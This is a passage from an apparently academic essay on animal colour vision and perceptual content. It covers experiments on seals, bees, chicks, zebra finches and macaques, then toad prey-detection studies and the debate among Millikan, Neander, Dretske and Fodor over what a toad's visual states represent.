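The argument assumes that Luca would have counted a difference in colour as a difference. He may not have, because he first learned the task with shapes, and a blue square and a green square have the same shape. But he had extended the task to brightness without training, and in the new test he earned a fish whenever he signalled "different" for blue and green. It would be strange if he saw the colours and kept ignoring them.

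### Seals in bright light

Scholtyssek and colleagues concluded that harbour seals are colour-blind. Their own experiments support this only for dim light, and each tested one seal. For brighter light they relied on electrical recordings from seals' eyes, which had shown no contribution from cones even at 495 lux, bright enough for people to see with their cones. Crognale and colleagues had instead attributed a sensitivity peak at about 510 nanometres in their recordings to the cones. Genetic evidence later placed the peak of the seals' cones at 545 to 560 nanometres, which makes it more likely that the recorded signals came from rods.

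Two years later, a German group reported the opposite result in bright light. In *Rod-cone based color vision in seals under photopic conditions*, Schramme, Oppermann and Neumeyer (2016) trained two harbour seals and two fur seals to find a triangle on one of three grey fields. The seals could find a grey triangle if it differed from its background by just over 3 per cent in brightness. They could also find blue, green and yellow triangles with minimal or no brightness contrast. The researchers concluded that seals compare signals from rods and cones even in daylight.

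Both groups could be right, since they tested seals at different light levels. But a threshold of 3 per cent makes the bright-light experiment harder to control, because even a small error in matching brightness would give the seals a usable cue. Hanke and colleagues argue that neither this study nor the earlier ones fully controlled the surrounding light, and they advise caution about colour vision in sea lions and fur seals. Hanke worked with Scholtyssek on Luca's training and so is not a neutral judge, but the objection is reasonable. An undetected brightness cue would make a colour-blind seal appear to see colour, but could not explain why Luca treated blue and green as the same. Whether seals can see colour in bright light remains an open question.

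### Breaking down a success rate

A success rate supports a claim about colour vision only after researchers break it down by brightness, calculated from the animal's own sensitivity. Some animals pass this check. Roth, Balkenius and Kelber (2008), in *The Absolute Threshold of Colour Vision in the Horse*, trained a horse called Chap to choose blue over green in light as dim as moonlight. Blue was the darker colour in 52 per cent of his correct choices, whether the researchers calculated brightness for his rods or his long-wavelength cones. The corresponding figure for Nick was about 36 per cent.

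People can't reliably judge by eye which cues an animal can use. In *Through an animal's eye*, Brebner, Loconsole and colleagues (2024) give the example of quinine, a bitter substance researchers use to punish bees for wrong choices. Quinine solution looks like water to us, but it absorbs ultraviolet light, so bees may be able to see which drops to avoid. None of the 22 recent papers that Brebner and colleagues checked mentioned this.

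Breaking down the choices can also reveal a pattern in what looks like failure. Yovanovich, Koskela and colleagues (2017), in *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, moved blue and green prey dummies in front of frogs and toads and rewarded them with a mealworm for snapping at the green one. The pairs covered every possible brightness relationship for the animals' receptors. In bright light the toads mostly chose green, while the frogs were still choosing each colour about equally often after 120 trials. But sorting the same choices by brightness showed that the frogs had mostly snapped at the darker dummy. The toads' choices did not depend on brightness, and most of the toads kept choosing green in light too dim for people to distinguish the colours.

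These frogs can distinguish blue from green, so the fact that they ignored the difference when hunting does not show that they were colour-blind. In another experiment, Yovanovich and colleagues put frogs of the same species in dark containers with a blue window and a green one above them. The windows stimulated the frogs' green-sensitive rods equally, yet the frogs jumped towards one more often than the other, even in the dimmest light in which they could see.

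## Bees, butterflies and chicks: from telling lights apart to seeing an object's colour

The frogs that jumped towards one of two coloured windows were telling blue light from green, but they may not have seen either window as having a colour. Biologists' usual test of colour vision doesn't show whether an animal sees things as coloured either. An animal passes if it can tell two lights apart by their spectrum, whatever their intensity, and bacteria, plants and machines can do that too.

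Skorupski and Chittka use such cases to argue that the test is too easy. Cyanobacteria contain light-sensitive molecules with different spectral sensitivities, and chemical reactions inside the cell combine their signals. The plants and fruit-sorting machines mentioned earlier also pass. A machine that compared the light from a lemon in two bands of the spectrum would avoid the mistakes Nick the seal made with brightness, and it might tell yellows apart more finely than a bee can. If bees see colour and the machine does not, it can't be because bees discriminate better.

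Skorupski and Chittka propose that colour vision requires vision in the ordinary sense, forming an image in which objects have shapes and positions. The colours must also belong to the objects, so that an animal can learn the colour of one object and recognise it on another of a different shape. Requiring an image excludes plants and bacteria. But a sorting machine with a camera also forms an image, so the proposal depends mostly on the requirement for learning and recognition.

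### Feeding on blue, laying eggs on green

Many insects respond to certain wavelengths in a fixed way, which biologists call wavelength-specific behaviour. For example, ultraviolet and violet light makes whiteflies start migrating, and green-yellow light makes them land. An insect could do this without comparing signals from different receptor types. One type might drive flight and another landing, with each pathway colour-blind on its own.

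If so, univariance implies that a behaviour driven by a single receptor type should depend on wavelength exactly as that receptor does. The small cabbage white butterfly, *Pieris rapae*, provides a test. Its receptors have peak sensitivities near 340, 380, 480, 560 and 620 nanometres. Violet light makes the butterfly fly towards open space, blue light makes it feed and green light makes it lay eggs. Skorupski and Chittka compared published measurements of these responses with the sensitivities of the receptors, and found that no one-to-one pairing of receptors with behaviours explains the responses. Behaviour can be more narrowly tuned to wavelength than the receptors that drive it, so signals from different receptors must interact.

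The glow-worms described earlier provide similar evidence, since males reject the brighter of two green lights if it also contains some blue. Hawkmoths feed from white artificial flowers that reflect no ultraviolet, and ignore flowers that look equally white to us but also reflect it. Song and Lee (2018), in *Toward a Mechanistic Understanding of Color Vision in Insects*, contrast "true color vision" with wavelength-specific behaviour, which they describe as strongly dependent on brightness. Brightness alone can't explain the glow-worms' or hawkmoths' choices, because adding light makes the lure or the flower less attractive.

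A simple mechanism using the imaginary receptors A and B could produce such a choice. Suppose A drives the male's approach and B suppresses it twice as strongly, so the strength of the approach is A − 2B. Ten units of green light give 8 − 4 = 4, and twenty give 16 − 8 = 8, so the male prefers the brighter light. Adding ten units of blue to the brighter light raises A to 20 and B to 10. The approach strength for that light falls to 20 − 20 = 0, so the male flies to the dimmer one.

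This subtraction could take place in the circuits that control movement rather than in the visual system. These circuits commonly inhibit one another, because an animal can't do two incompatible things at once. Suppose a blue receptor drives the butterfly's feeding circuit, a green receptor drives its egg-laying circuit, and each circuit inhibits the other. Light of an intermediate wavelength excites both circuits, and each weakens the other's response. The butterfly then feeds in response to a narrower band of wavelengths than the blue receptor responds to, and lays eggs in response to a narrower band than the green receptor responds to. An experimenter would measure sharp tuning to wavelength, even though the butterfly's visual system contained no colour signal. The result of the subtraction would exist only as a stronger or weaker tendency to lay eggs, and the butterfly could not remember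 it or use it for anything else.

So egg-laying on green leaves doesn't show that the butterfly sees the leaves as green, or that it can't see colour. Skorupski and Chittka illustrate the second mistake with people. In December 1997 a Pokémon cartoon that alternated red and blue frames at 12 hertz triggered seizures in 685 Japanese children and some adults, about three quarters of whom had never had one before. A later study of brain activity traced the effect to wavelengths around 650 nanometres, and found that flicker in brightness at the same rate had no effect. An observer who knew only this about people would credit them with only a fixed response to red light. Similarly, ultraviolet light triggers escape flight in many insects, yet in bees the ultraviolet receptor also contributes to colour vision.

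### Four grades

In *From spectral information to animal colour vision*, Kelber and Osorio (2010) sort animals into four grades by what they use the spectrum for, rather than into those with and without colour vision. The lowest grade covers animals that only seek out suitable light. In 1888 John Lubbock reported that water fleas, which swim towards light, prefer yellow light to a white light that is more intense at every wavelength. A year later, according to Kelber and colleagues, an anonymous critic objected that we cannot conclude that animals see merely because sense organs like ours direct their movements. The table lists the four grades with examples from this and earlier sections.

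| Grade | Use of the spectrum | Evidence it calls for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding suitable light, even without an image-forming eye | Movement that depends on the spectrum and not just on intensity | Lubbock's water fleas |
| 2 | Innate preferences for objects such as food or mates | Unlearned choices among objects that depend on the spectrum | Hawkmoths at white flowers |
| 3 | Learned colours | Successful training on a colour that the experimenter picks | Von Frisch's bees |
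| 4 | Colour appearance, such as hue, saturation and categories | Tests of which colours an animal treats as alike | Chicks and zebra finches |

The step from the second grade to the third matters most for perceptual content. Kelber and Osorio regard the ability to learn an arbitrary colour as evidence that the animal's nervous system represents colour. A glow-worm's attraction to green could have evolved, but a bee has to learn which coloured paper von Frisch chose to put sugar on. To learn this, the bee needs a signal that differs between the papers before it associates either with food, and it must keep some record of that signal until its next visit.

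This argument is strong but not conclusive, because training might only change the strength of the connections between each receptor and the approach circuit, so that the blue receptor comes to drive approach and the green receptor to suppress it. The bee would then have learned to go to blue without a separate state that represented blue. However, a single set of connections would not be enough for a bee that treats the same colour differently in different situations. Skorupski and Chittka cite experiments in which bees learned several colours at once and chose between them according to where they were, and others in which a colour signalled which task to perform. It is simpler to suppose that such a bee has one colour signal with several uses than that it has a separate set of connections for every situation.

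Kelber and Osorio write that little is known about the fourth grade in animals, and that awareness of colour, which belongs to none of the grades, is hard to test.

### From a blue square to a blue triangle

Transfer tests show whether an animal recognises a learned colour on a new object. In experiments that Skorupski and Chittka describe, bees and wasps learned to find a reward on a blue square and not on a yellow one. When the experimenters offered new shapes, the insects reliably chose a blue triangle. An insect that had memorised the blue square as a single pattern would have had no reason to choose the triangle.

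If the insects couldn't tell a triangle from a square, the test would not have involved a new shape for them. The experimenters checked this with a black triangle and a black square. The insects chose the square, so they could see the difference and had learned the rewarded card's shape as well as its colour. They could use either one when the other was no help.

Training with only blue and yellow does not rule out that the bees used brightness, since the two cards may have differed in how strongly they stimulated the bee's green receptor. The grey-card test controls for brightness but uses cards of a single shape. Together, the two experiments show that bees can find blue by its spectrum and can apply what they have learned about a card of one shape to a card of another.

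It is less clear whether the bee represents the triangle as blue or only detects blue light from the triangle's direction. A bee that remembered blue without tying it to any object would also land there. Skorupski and Chittka want animals to learn colour together with shape as well as separately from it. A task that combines the two would reward blue squares and yellow triangles but not yellow squares or blue triangles. Neither colour nor shape alone predicts the reward, so a bee could succeed only by registering which colour went with which shape.

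### The same card under a different light

In everyday speech we say that a tennis ball is yellow, and not merely that it is yellower than the court. Wilkins and Osorio (2019), in *Object colours, material properties and animal signals*, use this example to argue that biologists should study colour as a property of objects, where most have studied differences between colours. A surface's contribution to its colour is the fraction of light it reflects at each wavelength, but the eye receives only the reflected light, which also depends on the lighting. If $E(\lambda)$ is the light that falls on a card and $S(\lambda)$ is the fraction that the card reflects, then receptor type $i$ catches

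$$Q_i = \int E(\lambda)\,S(\lambda)\,R_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda.$$

A blue card in white light and a white card in blue light can produce the same catches in every receptor. Colour constancy means treating a surface as the same colour when the illumination $E$ changes, and an animal can't achieve it using only the light from one surface.

A bee can use light from the rest of the scene to correct for a change in lighting. Suppose that a card gives a reading of 60 in the bee's blue receptor and 30 in its green receptor, while the average for the whole scene is 40 in each. In the evening, every blue reading falls by half and every green reading rises by half. The card now gives 30 and 45, so a bee that compared the raw signals would find the green one larger. The scene averages are now 20 and 60, and dividing each of the card's readings by the matching average gives 1.5 and 0.75, the same as before.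 Receptors do something like this because each type becomes less responsive when the surrounding light stimulates it strongly. The correction is only approximate, since a real change of lighting doesn't alter a receptor's readings from all surfaces by the same factor.

*Colour constancy in insects* (Chittka, Faruq and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1969 experiment that closely resembles the grey card under special lighting imagined at the start. Mazokhin-Porshnyakov trained honeybees to pick a yellow square from among greys, then let them choose between the yellow square in sunlight and a grey square lit through a yellow filter, so that both sent the same spectrum to the eye. The bees chose the yellow square. If they had been looking only for the light they had learned, they should have had no preference.

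The two squares also had to match in the ultraviolet, but experimenters gained full control of ultraviolet lighting only later. In 1988 Werner and her colleagues built a five-by-five checkerboard of 13 coloured glass filters and 12 black squares, lit from behind with a mixture of ultraviolet, blue and green light. The display was the only source of light in the room. After training bees to find one filter, they changed the mixture so that a different filter, the "matching plate", gave off exactly the same light as the training filter had before. Bees with perfect colour constancy should have chosen the training filter as often as before, while bees without constancy should have switched to the matching plate.

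The bees recognised the training filter with high accuracy for most combinations of filter and lighting, but did less well with some changes, so their constancy is only partial. Black looks much the same under any light, so the bees could not have succeeded by comparing a filter with the black squares next to it.

Chittka and colleagues warn that the results of many constancy tests have a simpler explanation. In an earlier experiment, bees found a yellow card among green ones both in direct sunlight and under blue sky. The yellow card may have looked different under blue sky, and the bees may have chosen it because it was still the closest to what they remembered. Werner's design excludes this explanation, because bees choosing whatever was closest to the light they remembered would have chosen the matching plate.

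*Colour constancy in diurnal and nocturnal hawkmoths* raises another possibility, that the butterflies in one experiment may have learned to choose the reddest colour on offer. The reddest surface usually stays the reddest when the lighting changes. Werner's bees could have used a similar rule for filters at the extremes of the display, but it would have been much less useful for the filters in between, and she tested colours from several regions of the bee's range.

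Later experiments used lighting closer to what bees encounter outdoors. Lotto and Wicklein trained bumblebees on a display of four panels, each under a different light. The bees found the target colour in all four, even when one of the lights was new to them. In a simulated woodland with patches of daylight and leaf shade, bumblebees were worse at telling two similar colours apart than under uniform light. They crossed between patches less often than expected by chance, which would reduce errors caused by imperfect colour constancy.

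### Chicks that prefer orange

An animal that recognises a colour in new light may still not group colours as people do when they class many shades as red. To find out which colours an animal treats as alike, experimenters train it on some colours and test it on others. *Generalization of learned preferences covaries with behavioral flexibility in red junglefowl chicks* describes one such procedure. Over seven training sessions, two-week-old chicks found food in red and yellow cones but not in grey ones. An hour later they met nine empty cones: three grey, three in one of the rewarded colours and three orange. The experimenters recorded each chick's first ten choices. Leaving all the cones empty prevented the chicks from learning about orange during the test.

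Jones, Osorio and Baddeley (2001), in *Colour categorization by domestic chicks*, found that chicks trained on red and greenish-yellow preferred orange to the colours that had brought them food. Chicks trained on green and blue also preferred intermediate colours. In a companion report, Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2001) add that chicks did not extend their preference to colours on the red-yellow line that lay outside the trained pair. Chicks trained on complementary colours also did not generalise across the grey between them.

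It is tempting to conclude that the chicks had formed a category running from red to yellow, with orange as its best example. But two separate memories could produce the same preference. Suppose that a chick's response to a new colour falls off on either side of each trained colour along a bell-shaped curve of width $\sigma$, and that the responses add up. If the trained colours are a distance $d$ apart, the total response to a colour at position $x$ is

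$$e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2} + e^{-(x-d)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

This sum has a single peak halfway between the trained colours when $d$ is less than $2\sigma$, and two peaks, one near each trained colour, when $d$ is larger. A chick could therefore prefer orange because its memories of red and yellow overlap, and ignore grey because complementary colours are too far apart. It is harder to explain why the chicks refused colours beyond the trained pair, because each curve should spread outwards as well as inwards. Baddeley and colleagues favour a statistical model in which the chick infers what range of colours signals food. On either account the chick is sensitive to how similar colours are, beyond just telling them apart, but it need not divide them into kinds.

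### A boundary between red and orange

Experiments with zebra finches have tested more directly whether animals divide colours into kinds. Male finches have beaks that range from light orange to dark red, and females prefer the redder ones. Caves, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, asked whether females see this range as continuous or divide it in two. If females perceive the colours categorically, they should group them, and they should also tell two colours apart more easily when the two lie on opposite sides of a boundary than when they are equally different but on the same side.

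Caves and colleagues chose eight colours from across the range of male beak colours, numbered 1 to 8 and about equally spaced according to a model of finch vision. They trained 26 females to flip paper discs for millet seeds. Some discs were one solid colour, and others, which hid the food, had two halves of different colours. Each trial used six discs, two of them two-coloured, and the bird passed if it flipped both of those before any solid one. A bird that could not see the difference between the halves would pass about one time in fifteen $(2/6 \times 1/5)$.

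The researchers first paired the colour at each end of the range with every other colour. Birds were 31 per cent more likely to pass with colours 1 and 6 than with 1 and 5, and 34 per cent more likely to pass with 5 and 8 than with 6 and 8. This suggested a boundary between 5 and 6. The researchers then tested pairs two steps apart, and birds passed 26 percentage points more often when the pair straddled the boundary. Crossing the boundary helped them about as much as adding three steps of colour difference would have.

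Brightness was again a problem, because both the beaks and the discs varied in brightness as well as colour. Crossing the boundary was so closely tied to brightness differences that the researchers could not include both in one statistical model, so they compared separate models. The one with the boundary fitted the results clearly better. Some pairs also had similar brightness contrasts but different pass rates, such as the pair 4 and 6 and the pair 6 and 8. Tests with matching shades of grey showed that brightness does affect performance in this task. Caves and colleagues conclude that brightness may help to form the categories but can't account for them on its own, which seems fair. Zipple (2019), in *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges*, also reports two categories between blue and green, though they are less clear-cut.

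An experiment with macaque monkeys raises a more general doubt. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) showed four monkeys a coloured spot and, after a delay of less than a second, four colours to choose from, one of which matched the spot exactly. Only the match brought a reward. If an animal has a colour category, its mistakes should drift towards the centre of the category, as people's do in similar tasks. Over 209,456 trials, the monkeys' mistakes drifted towards a peach and a teal.

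But uneven spacing of the colours could cause the same drift. If some of the 64 test colours look more alike to a monkey than the colour chart implies, it will confuse them more often. A category should make an animal mistake an outlying colour for a central one more often than the reverse, whereas uneven spacing should make mistakes between neighbouring colours equally common in both directions. The monkeys' errors fitted uneven spacing better. Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques, whose colour receptors are almost the same as ours, share no colour categories, although one monkey seemed to have one of its own.

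The same doubt applies to the finches. If colours 5 and 6 look further apart to a finch than the model of its vision predicts, finches would do better with every pair that straddles the gap between them, and both predictions would come true without any category. Caves and colleagues argue that the receptors alone probably don't create such a gap, but they rely on recordings from pigeons. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* describes an older experiment in which pigeons switched from one match to another at nearly the same wavelengths even after the experimenters changed the training colours. This is good evidence that the boundaries are stable, but a gap in how the pigeons' visual system spaces colours could also produce them.

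### Does colour vision require constancy?

Philosophers disagree about which of these abilities makes a response perceptual. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that constancies separate perception from mere sensory registration. A light meter only registers light, so its reading changes whenever the light reaching it does. On Burge's view, a perceptual state keeps track of something in the environment while the stimulation changes. Werner's bees meet this standard, because they mostly still chose the trained filter when the light coming from it changed, and mostly ignored a different filter when the original light came from it.

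Davies (2018), in *Colour vision and seeing colours*, applies Burge's idea to colour and argues that constancy belongs to the nature of colour vision while categories do not. His argument, slightly condensed, runs:

1. An organism has colour vision if and only if it can achieve colour constancy.
2. Its constancy depends only on how well it can visually tell apart the reflectances of surfaces and the wavelengths of the light falling on them.
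3. An organism could match a normal human in both respects and have no colour categories.
4. So having colour categories is not part of the nature of colour vision.

The animal experiments fit the second and third steps fairly well. Bumblebees correct for the colour of the lighting and can also learn to use it as a cue. The macaques picked out matching colours accurately without sharing any categories. Davies relies on patients with optic aphasia for colours, who discriminate colours normally but sort them into categories very badly. If the finches do have categories, this doesn't count against Davies, because he claims only that colour vision can exist without them.

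Skorupski and Chittka reject the first step. They point out that green shrubs and dry grassland can seem the same shade at twilight, although daylight shows that they differ. Colour constancy has failed, but the viewer still sees the scene in colour. Bees and people have only partial constancy, so anyone who makes it a requirement must specify how much is enough. Some patients with brain damage have impaired constancy but can still name colours and report seeing them.

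Davies can answer part of this. His requirement is an ability, and people can have an ability that fails in poor light. The patients are a harder case, but Skorupski and Chittka know of no injury that has completely abolished constancy while leaving the rest of vision intact. They also suggest why constancy and colour vision might go together. An unripe green fruit may reflect more light than a ripe red one at midday, and less at sunset. An animal with a single receptor type could never learn which fruit to pick by how light it looked. Animals may have begun comparing signals from different receptors to correct for such changes, and colour vision may be a by-product.

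Constancy looks weaker as a sufficient condition. Much of it comes from receptors adjusting separately to the surrounding light. An engineer could give the fruit-sorting machine the same ability by having it divide each reading by the reading from a white tile, and it would then recognise lemons under a new lamp. Davies's claim covers only organisms that discriminate visually, so the machine does not refute it. But the word "visually" is then what excludes the machine, since it would have constancy too.

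Skorupski and Chittka also imagine an animal whose receptors never adjust to the surrounding light, and they would not deny it colour vision for that reason. Suppose it could learn blue and transfer it from squares to triangles, but went to a grey card whenever a lamp made the card reflect the kind of light it had learned. Davies would have to say that it lacks colour vision, but it seems better to say that it has colour vision with a different content. Its state could represent the light reaching it, and would then be accurate, because that light is the kind it had learned. Werner's bees, by contrast, followed the filter as the light changed, and when their correction fell short and they landed on the matching plate, they were wrong about the plate.

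## The toad and its prey: which property is represented

Werner could test whether her bees followed a surface or the light coming from it, because she controlled the two separately. Such tests are harder when the properties nearly always occur together, as they do for frogs and toads that hunt small animals. A worm crawling past a toad is food, but it is also a small, elongated thing moving in the direction of its long axis, and it casts a moving image on the toad's retina. If we grant that a toad about to snap at the worm has a state that represents something, we can still ask which of these properties the state represents.

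### The frog's "bug perceivers"

Early studies of the frog's retina used small spots of light. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues used a wider range of stimuli, including things a frog might eat. They laid a frog on a cork platform facing the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and moved small objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside. Meanwhile, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain.

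They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responded to sharp edges, moving or still; another only to moving edges; and another to dimming. The remaining kind, which they named "net convexity detectors", responded when a small dark object entered the part of the scene the fibre covered. The object could be up to 3 degrees across, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. A straight edge had no effect. When a fibre covered an area about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide produced no response if it entered side first, but a good response if it entered corner first.

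In one demonstration, Lettvin and colleagues waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not respond. They then used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1 degree across, over the photograph, and the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the response disappeared. They were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

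The name fits the way frogs hunt, since according to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move but will leap at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. But the object on the photograph was not a bug, and "small dark thing moving against its background" describes the results just as well. The frogs also lay still throughout, so the recordings show which stimuli excite the fibres but not which ones make a frog snap.

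### Stripes that move lengthwise and crosswise

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a German neuroscientist, began studying the behaviour of toads in the 1960s and later looked for the nerve cells responsible for it. In his standard experiment, a toad sits in a round glass vessel while a motor moves a piece of black cardboard around the outside. If the toad treats the cardboard as prey, it keeps turning to face it and may snap, hitting the glass with its tongue. The experimenter counts the turns and snaps.

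*Question of Prey Feature Detectors* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) describes tests that began with a black square 2.5 millimetres wide, moving 70 millimetres from the toad's eye. The experimenters lengthened the square into stripes 2, 4, 8 and 10 times as long as its width, either along the direction of movement or across it. The 20 toads tested turned more often toward stripes moving lengthwise, like a worm, than toward the same stripes moving crosswise. The longer a crosswise stripe was, the less the toads responded to it.

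To measure the preference, Ewert and colleagues compared the average response to a stripe moving lengthwise, $R_W$, with the average response to the same stripe moving crosswise, $R_A$:

$$D = \frac{R_W - R_A}{R_W + R_A}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the toads respond equally to both stripes, and 1 if they respond only to the lengthwise one. In *Apomorphine Alters Prey-Catching Patterns in the Common Toad*, Glagow and Ewert (1999) used a bar of 4 by 28 millimetres. Toads turned towards it and snapped when it moved lengthwise, but did not respond when it moved crosswise. They reacted to the lengthwise bar about 20 times in 30 seconds, so $D$ is $(20 - 0)/(20 + 0) = 1$. That rate may be higher than a typical toad's, because Glagow and Ewert selected toads that responded about that often. In *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, Wang and Ewert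 (1992) also selected their toads, choosing those that turned towards a stripe of 2.5 by 30 millimetres 20 to 40 times in the first minute.

Ewert and colleagues then compared the toads' behaviour with the firing of six types of nerve cell. For lengthwise stripes, the correlation between firing and the toads' responses was 0.9 for all six types. For crosswise stripes, it was 0.9 only for T5(2) cells, which are in the optic tectum, the toad's main visual area. For the other five types, it was between 0.2 and 0.8.

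Later recordings from freely moving toads linked these cells more closely to hunting. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that a T5(2) cell fired a strong burst just before the toad turned towards a lengthwise stripe. When the same stripe moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. The cell's selectivity depends on a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, which inhibits the tectum when a stripe moves crosswise. After the experimenters destroyed part of this region, the cell also fired strongly at crosswise stripes and the toad hunted them. Toads with such damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee from large ones.

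Ewert calls the T5(2) cells "prey detectors" rather than "worm detectors" because they respond to other shapes as well, though they respond best to worm-like stripes. By "prey" he means the class of shapes that toads hunt in these tests. That class includes cardboard shapes, so we cannot infer from the name whether the toad represents food or only a moving shape.

### What the experiments can separate

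The toad's snapping is consistent with at least four descriptions of what the toad represents: a worm, food, a small elongated thing moving lengthwise, or a pattern on its retina.

The experiments are strong evidence against "worm" as the property represented. Wang and Ewert point out that toads also hunt caterpillars, ground beetles, woodlice and millipedes, which move in the direction of their long axis too. Toads can also see differences between worm-like shapes. If the same dummy keeps circling, a toad gradually stops responding to it (habituation). Wang and Ewert waited until toads turned towards a small rectangle fewer than three times a minute, then replaced it with a triangle of the same length and height. The toads began hunting again, so they could distinguish the two shapes. Since toads that have not been habituated hunt both shapes about equally, whatever state starts the hunt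 is insensitive to some differences that toads can see.

Any single pattern on the retina is also a poor candidate. A stripe 5 millimetres wide at a distance of 140 millimetres casts the same image as one 2.5 millimetres wide at 70 millimetres, but toads respond, within limits, to the actual size of prey rather than the size of its image. Ewert found the same in the T5(2) cells of freely moving toads, while cells in the retina responded to the size of the image. The direction of movement on the retina doesn't matter either, as long as the stripe moves along its length. A horizontal stripe draws prey-catching when it moves horizontally but not when it moves vertically. The retinal patterns that make a toad snap have little in common apart from the kind of object that produces them, much as the lights reflected by a blue card have little in common apart from the card. This counts against a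 sceptic who lists all these patterns and claims that the toad represents "one of these patterns".

Ewert found that toads snap at the front end of a black stripe moving across a white background, but when the stripe is white on black they aim at its rear end and usually miss. His explanation is that toads aim where the scene gets darker. A black stripe darkens the scene at its front end, while a white stripe does so at its rear end, where it uncovers the dark background. This explanation identifies the cue that guides the snap, but it doesn't settle whether toads represent the object or the pattern on the retina, though the result may seem to favour the retinal pattern. A toad would snap behind the white stripe whether it used the darkening to locate an object, and was wrong about where the object was, or represented the darkening itself, and was right.

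It is even harder to tell whether the animals represent food or moving shapes. Toads hunt pieces of cardboard that have the right shape and movement, and frogs ignore motionless insects, which are food. These results are compatible with the animals representing food, because they may mistake the cardboard for food and fail to notice the insects, although the results look like strong evidence that they represent the moving shape. People also detect things by imperfect signs, and a person who bites into a wax apple may still have seen it as an apple. The tests reveal which sign the toad uses for hunting, but not whether it represents that sign or the food that usually comes with it.

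Learning could help show which property the toad represents, because an animal that represents food might change its response when a sign stops predicting food. Toads habituate to a cardboard dummy, which never feeds them, but this does not show that they have discovered that the dummy is not food. They also habituate to real prey that keeps moving in the same place, and they respond again when the same prey moves elsewhere.

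Hand-feeding is more promising. Toads that repeatedly receive food from a person's hand start hunting things they would normally ignore or avoid. If experimenters then inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in learning, the original preference for worm-like shapes returns. The toads may have learned that a hand signals food. But they also become more responsive to other large moving objects, so hand-feeding may only have weakened the inhibition that normally stops them hunting such things. In a stronger test, experimenters would teach toads to hunt one arbitrary shape and ignore another of the same size, as von Frisch taught bees to visit one colour among many.

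### Food or a moving shape

Many philosophers have tried to determine what such states represent from their history. A small elongated thing moved near a toad's ancestor, certain cells fired, the animal snapped and swallowed food, and the food helped it survive and breed. Natural selection favoured animals in which this sequence often succeeded. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both accept this history, but they base content on different parts of the sequence.

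In *Biosemantics* (1989), Millikan determines what a signal represents by looking at the systems that use it. The toad's snapping and digestion use the signal from its visual cells, and historically they have done their job only when the signal coincided with food. On her account the signal therefore represents food, and a toad that snaps at cardboard has misrepresented the cardboard as food. Millikan does not require the signal to be reliable. A beaver's tail slap represents danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because the other beavers' dive for safety is useful only when there is danger.

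Millikan's account explains why snapping at cardboard is a mistake, but it may credit animals with contents they cannot distinguish. Paul Pietroski, in *Intentionality and Teleological Error* (1992), imagines creatures called kimus that are attracted to red. Each morning they climb a hill towards the red light of dawn, and selection preserves the attraction because the climb happens to keep them away from predators below. Millikan's account seems to imply that a kimu's state represents the absence of predators, although a kimu might not recognise a predator standing in front of it. It seems more natural to say that the kimu sees red. Millikan can accept this surprising result, since she never claimed that an animal must be able to recognise what its states represent.

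Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), which discusses Ewert's experiments at length, bases content on what a sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection favoured toads whose visual cells fired when something of a certain size and shape moved in a certain way, so on her account the cells represent that combination of properties. They do not represent nutritional value, because it does not make them fire. A healthy toad that snaps at cardboard therefore represents it correctly, even though it gets no food. A toad with a damaged pretectal thalamus misrepresents a crosswise stripe, because its cells respond to something they do not have the function of responding to.

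The cells also respond to patterns on the retina, so Neander has to explain why they do not represent those patterns. She argues that responding to the retinal pattern is a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round. The toad's response to an object's actual size supports this, because its brain has to correct for distance to respond that way.

Critics object that Neander leaves too little room for error, since we want to be able to say that a toad fooled by cardboard has made a mistake. But her account describes the toad's vision in the terms Ewert needs to explain it. He can explain the firing of a T5(2) cell by the length of a stripe and its direction of movement, and whether the stripe is nutritious adds nothing to that explanation. Neander's answer therefore seems better than Millikan's for the narrower question of how the toad perceptually represents its prey, though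 we need to mention food to explain why toads snap at all.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske holds that a state gets its content from the information it carries while an animal is learning to use it. Once learning is over, other things can trigger the state and produce an error. Ewert reports that toads prefer worm-like stripes soon after metamorphosis, before they have caught any prey, so this account doesn't fit them neatly. Dretske later allowed that evolution, as well as learning, can give a state the function of carrying certain information.

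His strict definition of information supports the view that the toad represents a moving shape. A signal carries the information that something is food only if, given the signal, the thing is certain to be food. Wang and Ewert mention that a toad might approach windblown leaves as prey. If such leaves existed when the toad's visual system evolved, the signal never carried the information that food was present, though it may have carried information about size, shape and movement.

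Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) considers bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets steer them downwards, away from oxygen-rich water that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up to their deaths. We could say that they misrepresent where the safe water is, or that they correctly represent the direction of the magnetic field. Dretske thought another test, based on learning, could decide such cases. If an animal can keep learning new signs of food, its state has no fixed list of signs to represent, and only the food stays the same. Hand-fed toads might meet this condition, but only if they have learned a new sign and not just become less selective.

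### Can selection choose?

Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection does not determine which of the two descriptions is correct. In his example, a frog snaps at flies. If all the small dark moving things around the frog are flies, a mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for catching small dark moving things will catch the same number of flies, and selection depends on how many the frog eats.

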